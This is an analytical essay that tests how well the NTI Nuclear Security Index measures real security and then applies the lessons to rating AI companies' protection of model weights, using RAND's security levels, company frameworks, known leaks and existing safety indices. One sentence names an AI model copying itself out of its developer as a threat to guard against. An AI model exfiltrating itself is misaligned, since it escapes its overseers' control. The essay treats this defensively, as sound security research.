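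Business regulation provides better evidence, because researchers can ask the firms. *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the World Bank's estimates of how long legal procedures should take with managers' survey answers about their own experience. The estimates were a poor guide to how long firms waited. Where enforcement was weak, what happened to a firm depended more on the deal it could make with officials than on the written rule. The gap between rules and practice is probably smaller at nuclear sites, which are fewer and more closely supervised than ordinary businesses, but NTI has no comparable survey to measure it.

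Governments may also pressure the people who compile a popular ranking. The World Bank ended its business ranking in 2021, after investigators concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from the bank's leaders. NTI has some protection against this because it publishes all its data, and outsiders can check many of the answers against published laws. They cannot check the answers that rest on private replies from governments.

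Governments would gain less from rules that exist only on paper if NTI also scored how regulators enforce them. For example, NTI could give points when a regulator publishes how many security inspections it carried out in the past year and how many times it ordered an operator to fix something. A thief couldn't use either total to work out which site was weak. A regulator could still inflate the number of inspections by making them shorter, but it would at least have to send inspectors to the sites.

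## Checking scores against what happened inside

Governments have argued mostly about whether NTI's scores are fair. Their validity, or how well they measure what they are said to measure, is harder to check. Economist Impact wanted the 2023 Index to encourage debate about what makes a country more likely to lose control of nuclear material or suffer sabotage. If the scores reflect that risk, serious failures should be less common in countries with high scores. But few failures become public, and three of the best-known ones happened in countries whose security rules NTI had scored well.

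### Why the record of failures is hard to use

Failures are not rare if minor ones count. NTI's second edition (2014) quoted the head of the IAEA as saying in 2013 that countries report more than a hundred thefts and other unauthorised activities a year. That figure includes incidents with radioactive sources, not just weapons-usable material. Reporting is voluntary, so a country with many reports may have poor security, or it may just be honest and good at noticing when something is missing. NTI gives a point for taking part in the IAEA's incident database, so countries that report their failures gain slightly in the ranking.

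Serious failures are much rarer, and governments have strong reasons to hide them. Suppose that 11 of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material protect it well, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year, and the other 11 protect it poorly, each with a 3 percent chance. Over the 14 years since the first edition, we would expect about 1.5 failures in the first group and 4.6 in the second. If outsiders heard about every failure in the first group but only a third of those in the second, they would count about 1.5 in each and miss the threefold difference in risk.

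These numbers are invented, but the problem affects the actual index, because several of the lowest-scoring countries are also among the most secretive. Even without secrecy, six failures would be too few to rule out luck. The known cases are more useful for finding out what went wrong at each site and whether any of NTI's questions could have revealed it.

### Three failures in countries with good rules

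| NTI's scores in January 2012, out of 100 | United States | United Kingdom | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| Security and control measures | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Quantities and sites | 22 | 12 | 50 |
| Later failure | Intruders at Y-12, 2012 | Guards asleep, reported in 2013 | Sabotage at Doel, 2014 |

In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building that holds most of the American stockpile of highly enriched uranium and stayed, singing, until a single guard arrived 20 minutes later. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, the alarms went off, but nobody came sooner because the guards were used to false alarms and the cameras covering the area were broken. The Energy Department's inspector general found "troubling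 displays of ineptitude" in the response, as well as poor maintenance and staff who misunderstood security protocols.

Six months earlier, NTI had given the United States 100 out of 100 for security and control measures, a score that only Australia, Hungary and the United Kingdom matched. The score was correct by the Index's own criteria, because the United States had the rules that NTI was looking for, but those rules did not ensure that broken cameras were repaired. An outsider could not have known that the cameras were broken, and a government would help thieves by publishing a list of them.

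The break-in showed that the outer defences failed at one of the most important sites in the country. It doesn't prove that a thief could have taken uranium, because the protesters did not get inside the building. The failure matters for interpreting a national score, because a country could have excellent security at dozens of minor sites and still be in danger if its main uranium store is poorly protected.

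Outsiders could have seen one of the weaknesses. According to POGO, an independent commission found a lack of federal oversight. The Energy Department supervises the contractors who run Y-12, and the NRC has no authority there. NTI could ask whether an independent body inspects military stocks, which make up most of the material, as well as civilian ones. Most governments could answer without revealing anything useful to a thief.

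The Durango Herald reported that NTI's 2014 edition cited the break-in as one of two recent incidents that exposed weaknesses in American control of nuclear material. However, the index had no obvious question through which the break-in could lower the American score, and the United States was still among the three highest-scoring nuclear-armed states that year. Repairs at the site were slow. The cover photograph of *Advancing Nuclear Security* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2014) shows a cable tie holding part of the outer fence together five months after the break-in.

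NTI's president, Joan Rohlfing, raised the British case in her speech launching the 2014 edition because she did not want to single out only the countries near the bottom. She said the press had reported a month earlier that guards at an important British nuclear weapons site were missing patrols because they were asleep for part of their shift (Rohlfing, 2014). A researcher could not have discovered this by reading British regulations, though a supervisor could have by visiting at night.

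The first Index had no questions on security culture, and the ones NTI added later would probably not have helped. Britain is now one of 14 countries that require operators to assess their staff's attitudes to security. An honest assessment might reveal that guards sleep on duty, but NTI gives a country the point for having the requirement and does not see the results.

In August 2014, an insider at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of oil from a turbine's lubrication system. The turbine overheated and was badly damaged. That January, NTI (2014) had named Belgium among the three most improved countries with weapons-usable material, but that edition covered only theft, not sabotage, so it would be unfair to count Doel as a wrong prediction.

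Even the present sabotage ranking might not have given a warning. It concentrates on equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and a steam turbine can be very expensive to lose without posing that danger. Vetting is also a weak defence against someone who has already passed it. NTI's most relevant question is probably the one on training staff to recognise a colleague who may be planning harm. NTI's *What the data shows* (2026) lists Belgium among five countries that have introduced requirements for training on both insider and cyber threats since 2020. If NTI had looked for such training in 2014, it might have found a gap in Belgium's rules. But 28 of the 50 countries and areas with material or facilities still don't require both kinds of training, so the gap would not have distinguished Belgium from most others.

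These cases do not show that high scores are associated with poor security. In the United States, Britain and Belgium, inspectors publish reports, and newspapers can print what they learn. If guards fell asleep at a plutonium store in North Korea, people outside the country probably wouldn't hear about it.

The United States and Britain also have more places where something can go wrong. If every site had a 1 percent chance of a serious lapse in a given year, a country with 50 sites would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one lapse, and a country with two sites about 2 percent. In 2012 both countries had low scores for quantities and sites, the category Indian analysts objected to. The number of sites may be an unfair measure of a government's diligence, but it is still useful for predicting failures.

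### What goes with a high score

Another way to test an index is to compare its scores with other measures. Economist Impact did this for the 22 countries in the 2023 theft ranking. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Compared with the 2023 theft score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Regulatory quality, from the World Bank | 0.89 |
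| Peacefulness, from the Global Peace Index | 0.87 |
| Income per head | 0.76 |

These correlations are very strong for measures of whole countries. With a correlation of 0.89, differences in regulatory quality could account for about 79 percent (0.89 squared) of the variation in the theft scores.

The encouraging reading is that good government produces good nuclear security. A well-run state can pay its guards, repair its cameras and prosecute corrupt officials, and a peaceful one has fewer armed groups that might attack a site. If the theft scores were unrelated to any of these things, it would be hard to believe they measured security.

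The other reading is that the Index partly measures good government itself. Its risk environment category, which makes up 16 percent of the 2023 total, includes conflict, corruption and the quality of governance. The Global Peace Index also covers conflict, along with safety and militarisation. Some of the correlation therefore comes from overlap between the Index and the measures it is compared with.

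This overlap is too small to explain the whole result. Suppose the risk environment category matched regulatory quality perfectly and the other 84 percent of the Index was unrelated to it. If scores on both parts varied equally between countries, the correlation between regulatory quality and the total score would be 0.16 ÷ √(0.84² + 0.16²), or about 0.19. If the risk environment scores varied twice as much, it would be about 0.36. For the correlation to reach 0.89, the other categories must also be closely related to regulatory quality.

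That relationship could still arise without any effect on security at the sites. The World Bank's measure reflects people's perceptions of how well a government can make and carry out sound policies and regulations. Much of NTI's research consists of checking whether a government has written regulations, ratified treaties and sent reports to the UN. A government with a competent civil service would do well on both, even if its sites were poorly guarded.

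NTI's 2012 results give some evidence that its security scores measured more than good government. Sweden scored highest of the 32 countries on societal factors (NTI's name at the time for the risk environment) but only 65 on security and control measures. Japan scored 89 on societal factors and 60 on security, while Russia scored 30 and 85. Across all 32 countries, the correlation between the two categories was about 0.5, so NTI's researchers were finding differences in security rules that a general measure of stability and corruption would have missed.

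It is less clear that those differences reflected how hard the material was to steal. Russia had more complete regulations than Sweden in 2012, but few people would choose to leave plutonium in Russia for that reason. To find out whether the rules themselves matter, a researcher would have to compare the number of failures in countries with similar governments but different scores. Nobody can do this well, because only 22 countries have enough material to be in the ranking and most of their failures are secret.

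Anyone can do part of the work by downloading NTI's 2023 data model, setting the weight of the risk environment to zero, and seeing how much of the 0.89 remains. The figures may have changed since, because NTI used new data on conflict and unrest for the 2026 edition. The index now ranks Belarus above France and the United States, which few general measures of good government would do.

### A second rating from the same kind of evidence

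Like NTI, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace rates nuclear security from outside. Its *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), compiled by researchers at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, also covers disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers score 27 countries on nuclear security, with a maximum of 38 points. A country can earn 20 points for joining treaties and putting international standards into its own rules, and 17 for efforts such as accepting foreign reviews, removing highly enriched uranium and contributing to the IAEA's fund. The last point is for supporting norms against attacks on nuclear facilities.

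The researchers also deduct up to 15 points for stocks of weapons-usable material and for having power reactors or reprocessing plants. A country loses 3 points for attacking another country's nuclear facilities, which is reasonable to condemn but has little to do with how well the attacker guards its own material.

China and France each received 18 of the 38 points, or 47.4 percent. They are also close in NTI's 2026 theft ranking, where France has 69 and China 65. A defender of either rating might cite the similarity as confirmation.

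The Hiroshima Report is weak confirmation of NTI's scores because the two ratings are not independent. Up to 4 of the report's 38 points come directly from NTI's 2023 scores. Its researchers average a country's result for security and control measures with its result in the sabotage ranking, and award the full 4 points for an average of 80 or more. They adopted this method in 2023 because NTI's Index was internationally recognised and would make their grading clearer and more objective. The two ratings also share some criteria, such as whether a country has ratified the convention on protecting nuclear material and named an authority to implement it.

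Removing the borrowed points would not solve the main problem, which is that both groups of researchers rely on public information. A government can gain points in both ratings for publishing a rule that its operators ignore, and lose points in both for keeping strict rules secret. Two people who read the same regulations will usually agree about what they contain, but both will be wrong about what happens in practice if operators don't follow them.

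The Hiroshima Report used to award points for preventing illicit trafficking, which is closer to an outcome than signing a treaty is. Its researchers dropped the item because they could not find good enough data for each country, so, like NTI, they ended up scoring what they could see.

Disagreement between the two ratings can be more informative. The Hiroshima Report lowered France's score by 2 points and China's by 1 from its previous edition, while NTI raised France's by 2 and China's by 1 between 2023 and 2026. These results don't contradict each other, because the periods differ and the Hiroshima Report gives extra credit for a country's actions in the past year, such as accepting a foreign review. But someone who read only the Hiroshima Report would get a different idea of whether security in France was improving than someone who read only the NTI Index.

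A better check would use evidence that neither group has, such as the results of mock attacks, the findings of IPPAS missions or anonymous surveys of guards. If countries with high scores also did well on these, there would be much better reason to trust the scores, because the scores and this evidence would be unlikely to share the same errors.

### A pandemic as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic did test another index that NTI helped to make. NTI published the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index) with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 began to spread. The index scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Much like the nuclear index, it was based on public documents, expert weights and many yes-or-no questions.

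The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th and Vietnam 50th. In the first year of the pandemic, the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the highest death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand and Vietnam had very few deaths.

Early statistical studies also found that countries with higher scores did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that the scores had little value for predicting reported deaths per million people up to July 2020. The share of people aged 65 or over was a much better predictor. Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores had a greater burden of COVID-19.

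Haider and colleagues also looked at the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts visit a country and review its health defences with officials. The two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.82), but neither predicted deaths well. Relying on agreement between the NTI Index and the Hiroshima Report is risky for the same reason, since both could be poor guides to what happens in a real incident.

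However, reported deaths are a biased measure. A country with good laboratories and death records will count more of its COVID-19 deaths, and the GHS Index gives points for detecting and reporting disease. Countries with high scores can therefore report more deaths even if fewer people actually died there. They also tend to be rich and have older populations, and older people were far more likely to die. Reporting bias also makes Y-12 hard to interpret, since open countries are more likely to find and publish their own failures.

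Later studies tried to correct for this and reached different conclusions. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) used estimates that included undetected infections in 177 countries up to September 2021. They found no meaningful relationship between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other more, and where there was less corruption.

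Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared GHS Index scores with age-adjusted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. After allowing for income, they found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates. This is the best evidence in favour of the index, but the result did not hold when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers had also helped to make the index.

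Together, the studies suggest that the scores may contain some information about how well countries would cope, but not enough to trust the ranking. Correcting for age and undercounting can change the general pattern, but it does not make the United States the country that coped best.

The GHS Index's *Methodology* (2026), which covers a new edition for Africa, describes the index as an assessment of existing capacities rather than a forecast, and says that the effects of an outbreak also depend on political decisions, the type of disease and chance. This is a fair defence, but it limits the ranking's use to governments and journalists, who want to know which countries are ready because they want to know which will do well in an outbreak.

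In 2019 the makers had given health systems and the risk environment less weight than other categories, but the pandemic showed that both were very important. So from 2021 they weighted all six categories equally, on the principle that an index should treat factors alike if nobody knows which matter most. They also increased the number of questions from 140 to 171. NTI still used expert weights for the nuclear index in 2023, and no event has shown whether the experts chose well.

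A nuclear version of this test would be harder to pass in one respect, because a thief needs only one badly guarded store and can choose which to attack. The coronavirus strained whole health systems in almost every country, so national averages had some chance of predicting the result. But nuclear operators need licences and answer to inspectors, while a pandemic plan depends on politicians who may ignore it and millions of people who may not cooperate. Written rules could therefore be a better guide to behaviour at nuclear sites than they were in the pandemic.

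### What a reader can infer from a score

A high score is good evidence that a country has published suitable rules, joined the main treaties and let outsiders see some of what it does, but weaker evidence that its sites are well guarded. Y-12 shows that a country can have a perfect score for security measures and still have broken cameras at a site that stores large amounts of highly enriched uranium.

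A missing rule can be more informative than an existing one. Suppose that 90 percent of well-guarded sites and 60 percent of badly guarded ones are in countries that require operators to screen staff before hiring them. Learning that a country has this rule would make the odds that one of its sites is well guarded only 1.5 times as high, because most badly guarded sites are in countries with the rule too. Learning that it lacks the rule would cut those odds to a quarter of what they were. These numbers are also invented, but any basic rule that most countries have will work roughly this way.

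This does not apply to a zero that a country received for keeping its regulations secret. A low total can also come from large stocks, many sites or a war nearby. India's 37 and North Korea's 25 have several of these causes, so the individual answers are a better guide than the total to how well either country guards its plutonium.

Small differences between countries' scores are not worth interpreting. The 2026 scores of 69 for France and 70 for Belarus don't show that material is easier to steal in France. A large fall in one country's score is more useful, because it can lead a reader to the specific change that caused it. Someone who looks up why the United States lost ten points will find that its regulator has lost some independence, and can then ask what its inspectors are still free to do.

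## What outsiders can already see of AI companies' security

AI companies hide the details of their security for the same reason governments hide the details of nuclear sites. But companies must satisfy customers, investors and regulators, and courts can make them give evidence, so outsiders sometimes learn things about a company that they would never learn about a plutonium store. Several organisations already rate AI companies on safety or openness, but they cover security only briefly and mostly grade what companies have written about it.

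### What an AI company has to protect

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief with the weights can also use the model without the company's restrictions and without the company seeing how it is used.

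An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original stays in place. The company finds out only if it notices the copying or if the copy turns up somewhere. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, though, and a transfer of that size is easier to notice or block than an email.

Research secrets, the techniques that make one company's models better than another's, lack this protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. They are less immediately useful than weights, since a thief would still need the computers and data to train a model.

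A company also has to keep control of its systems, because an intruder could do harm without stealing anything, by altering a model or switching off its safeguards. A model could also copy itself out of the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) treat preventing this as part of the same task as preventing theft. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety policies.

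The human attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, armed break-ins, software flaws and a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device. The experts disagreed about how feasible many of these were, especially for the most capable states. But they generally agreed that a company's staff were a significant risk, as they are at nuclear sites.

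### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. In nuclear terms, each level is a public design basis threat.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, fairly frequent software updates |
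| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests for employees, four layers |
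| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND assigned measures to levels by asking the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. It put a measure against a particular attack in the lowest level whose attackers had a feasibility rating above 1 for that attack. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

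A company cannot make up for a gap in one defense by strengthening another. If it has excellent protection against hackers but an employee will take a bribe, a thief will bribe the employee. NTI's formula is a worse model of theft because it lets a country's points for treaties offset its missing rules on guards.

RAND did not intend the levels as a standard for checking compliance, and warned that deciding whether a real system meets one is difficult and even controversial. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also said that no more than a few tens of people could safely have access to the weights, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Two competent reviewers could therefore put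 the same company at different levels.

The levels have nevertheless become a common vocabulary. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now gives engineers a first set of requirements for that level. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, RAND's researchers have proposed a national programme to reach SL5. In 2026 RAND extended the approach to research secrets, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining five matching levels.

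According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind uses the scale in its safety policy. The April 2026 version of the policy recommends SL2+ for a model that could give significant help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.

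DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles for each level, but not the concrete measures. There may be good reasons for this, since RAND expected companies to adapt its lists. Still, "SL3" in a company document indicates only which attackers the company intends to keep out, and readers can't use RAND's list to check which measures it has taken.

### What companies write about themselves

The main public evidence is the safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and how it will respond. A rater would use it as NTI's Index uses national regulations, with the large difference that companies write their own rules and can change them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises about when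 they would pause development.

Frameworks differ widely in what they disclose about security. Amazon's has nearly three pages on it and names the encryption standards the company uses. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says in its framework that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gives no detail. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a framework by June 2026.

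Stelling and colleagues found that even the more forthcoming companies were vaguest about their strictest protections. In the 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic described its lower security standard in six areas, from offices to suppliers, but gave only the intended outcomes of the higher one. OpenAI likewise gave details of its protections for models with "High" capability but few for those with "Critical" capability. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are prudently keeping their strictest protections secret or haven't yet worked out what they would be.

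Companies also publish a system card with most new models, which reports how the model did in tests. These cards often have a long section on cybersecurity, but it usually covers how well the model can attack other people's computers rather than how well the company guards its own servers. The model's hacking ability matters indirectly for security, because a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if stolen. A system card can be more useful when it states which security standard the company applied to the model, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but this is again the company's own account.

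### What the law makes them disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised copying or changes, though they may black out passages for security reasons. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have similar publication requirements.

Under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise more like a regulation. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" security than a promise to use a specific encryption standard.

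The law is weaker on thefts that have already happened. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that found a copy of its best model on a foreign server would not have to report it under this rule unless the theft led to death or injury.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must state which attackers their security is meant to stop and put measures in place to stop them. This is close to requiring a design basis threat. The measures must protect unreleased weights, guard against insiders and include testing of the defences. Signing is voluntary. Companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so officials there may know considerably more than the public does.

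### Certificates, filings and scans

Companies that sell to businesses usually have security certificates. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls work as described, while an ISO 27001 certificate covers how the company manages security risks. In both cases an outsider examines internal evidence, which NTI's researchers never do. But the company decides which systems the audit covers, so it could include the service that customers use and leave out the machines used to train the next model. Customers also normally have to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the full SOC 2 report.

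RAND's list for SL3 includes a US government standard for protecting sensitive information (NIST SP 800-171), and its list for SL4 includes the strictest standard for government cloud services (FedRAMP High). Each is only one of dozens of items, so a company with a FedRAMP High certificate has met one requirement for SL4 and might still let hundreds of people copy the weights. A missing certificate can be more informative than an existing one, as with basic nuclear rules, because a company without it can't fully comply with RAND's list.

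Companies listed on American stock exchanges, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, must describe each year how they manage cyber risks. They must also report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. False statements in these filings carry legal penalties, so the filings are more trustworthy than a blog post. But Alphabet might not have to report the theft of a model if the theft had little effect on its profits, even if it mattered a great deal to everyone else.

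Anyone can also examine the computers that a company exposes to the internet. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. NTI lacks this kind of evidence, which shows a company's practice rather than its written statements.

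Scans work best for finding carelessness, such as out-of-date software, leaked passwords and badly configured servers. These flaws are enough to let in the attackers that SL1 and SL2 are meant to stop. Scans reveal almost nothing about a bribed employee, a tampered chip or the system that stores the weights, which should not be visible from the internet. A bad result is therefore a warning, but a clean one is little evidence that a company could withstand a criminal syndicate, let alone a state.

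### Known leaks and break-ins

RAND's 2024 report counts one clear leak of a leading model's weights, and a second that is open to argument. Neither could be undone. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

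In both cases the leak came from people the company had trusted with a copy. Even a perfect rating of Meta's own network would not have revealed the risk. The number of outside organisations holding a copy of an unreleased model would have been a better warning, and a company could publish that number without helping a thief.

Other known cases concern research secrets. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, on the grounds that no customer data had been stolen. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and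 data centres. According to the indictment, over about a year he copied text into a notes app on his work laptop, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

The public learned of one case from a journalist more than a year later and of the other from a criminal court. The most capable attackers probably leave even less trace. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of reported thefts is therefore weak evidence of good security, as it is for nuclear sites.

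None of these four cases contradicted a published security level, because none of the companies had published a safety framework when the loss occurred. Some now have, but it would still be hard to refute a stated level. A company that claims SL3 says it can keep out criminals and insiders, so a theft by an intelligence agency would not disprove the claim. Outsiders would have to learn both that a theft had happened and who was behind it.

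Broken promises are much easier to catch when they concern publication. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing the results of its model tests, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. The company's draft framework had also set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those limits. Outsiders could see that the model card was missing and the limits were gone, but they could not check in the same way whether xAI's security standards were "appropriate".

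People who work with AI companies sometimes reveal how those companies handle security in practice. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, and expected this to become rarer. RAND's list rules out that practice from SL2 upwards, so if the speaker is right, some developers fall short of a level meant to stop only moderately determined hackers. But the speaker named no company, so a rater could not lower any company's score for it.

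### How existing ratings treat security

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six domains, using 37 indicators that each expert weighted as they saw fit. None of the indicators covers the protection of model weights. The institute says it can't assess this because companies rarely disclose it, and it looks instead at how companies test their models' hacking abilities.

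Companies' promises about security affect the grades a little, through the domain on safety frameworks. The reviewers credited DeepMind there for linking its models' abilities to RAND's security levels. That was a fair judgement of the document, which is clearer than most, but the reviewers had no evidence of whether DeepMind had reached those levels.

SaferAI's study is more detailed. It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. Three of the criteria concern security: whether the company says precisely what its measures are, whether it shows that they would be enough, and whether anyone outside the company checks.

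| Company | Security measures (SaferAI) | Whole framework (SaferAI) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 18% | Not rated |
| Microsoft | 49% | 18% | Not rated |
| Anthropic | 40% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 40% | 33% | C |
| Meta | 10% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | 0% | 16% | F |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | Not rated |

Amazon scores highest on security by a wide margin, although its framework as a whole is only average. This was probably easier for Amazon than for the others, because it sells cloud computing and already had to explain its security to customers. It also verifies some of its measures with formal methods, which check mathematically that a system does what it should, so its lead doesn't come only from writing more. Only Anthropic and OpenAI scored above zero on outside checks, with 25 percent each.

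These scores measure disclosure. Stelling and colleagues state that a company with strong security and a short document would score too low, and one that ignored its own detailed document would score too high. Silence scores 0 percent, as it often does in the NTI Index. The scores also date quickly. They cover frameworks from 2025, Anthropic has since replaced its own, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

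*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, measures only what companies disclose, so it doesn't require estimates of what they keep secret. It scores 13 companies on 100 questions, including whether a company discloses how it prevents the theft or unauthorised release of its weights and whether it discloses major security incidents. A company could refuse to answer both and still score 98. It could also earn the point for the first question by describing poor defences, because the point is given for disclosure.

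The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of the fall may be because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies that disclose little. NTI would have recalculated the older scores before comparing them. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed, so the decline is at least partly real.

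AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, used a wider range of evidence than SaferAI, including safety research. It gave Google DeepMind 20 percent overall and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, because Meta's framework made firmer commitments. Meta's score therefore depends heavily on whether a rater considers only promises. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it is no longer a guide to current practice.

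None of the four measures how likely a company is to stop a thief. The incidents and scans are better evidence of that, but they are too few and too uneven to rank companies by. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released some open-weight models, which anyone can download. There is no point in grading how well a company guards those, but its security still matters for the models it has not released.

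### Who answers the raters

The Future of Life Institute sent its 2026 survey to all nine companies, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Those five got the highest grades, just as the governments that replied to NTI in 2023 had the highest scores. Replying may itself raise a grade, since taking part is one of the 37 indicators. It can't raise it very much, because Z.ai replied and still got a D-, barely ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't reply. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the first edition.

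Stanford's researchers ask companies to write their own transparency reports. For the 2025 edition, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta did so, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six companies (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts in.

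SaferAI avoids this problem by reading only the published frameworks, and it quotes the text behind every score so that anyone can dispute it. A different problem is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of 12, though it discloses this.

The Future of Life Institute prints the companies' survey answers in full, so readers can see which findings rest on a company's own statements. NTI could copy this practice. The survey has sections on whistleblowing, outside testing, the internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. It has no section devoted to security, though companies could safely answer some questions about it, such as whether they have named the attackers they are trying to stop.

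## Designing a public rating of AI company security

The closest thing so far to an NTI-style rating of AI companies' security is a set of three yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the American government, including one to protect unreleased model weights. They looked for published evidence that each company had cybersecurity for its weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who could access the weights, and gave the company a zero if they found none.

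Eleven of the 16 companies got zero on all three questions, and none got full marks. The average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, which can't be right, because the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 points, or 21 percent.) Readers can't tell which of the 11 lacked these protections and which had them but hadn't written about them. A better rating would have to distinguish between these two cases.

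### Nine companies instead of 176 countries and areas

A rating of AI companies might cover only nine companies, as the Future of Life Institute's does. Researchers could then spend weeks on each one, but some of NTI's calculations would not work with so few companies.

NTI's rescaling between the lowest and highest scores would make each result depend heavily on which companies are included. Suppose a company earns 70 percent of the points, the best company 90 and the worst 20. Rescaling turns the 70 into 71. If the worst company leaves the rating and the next-worst has 50, the same 70 becomes 50, although the company's security hasn't changed. Companies do enter and leave such ratings. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek for one more round in its 2026 edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. An AI rating should therefore report the share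 of points earned, without rescaling.

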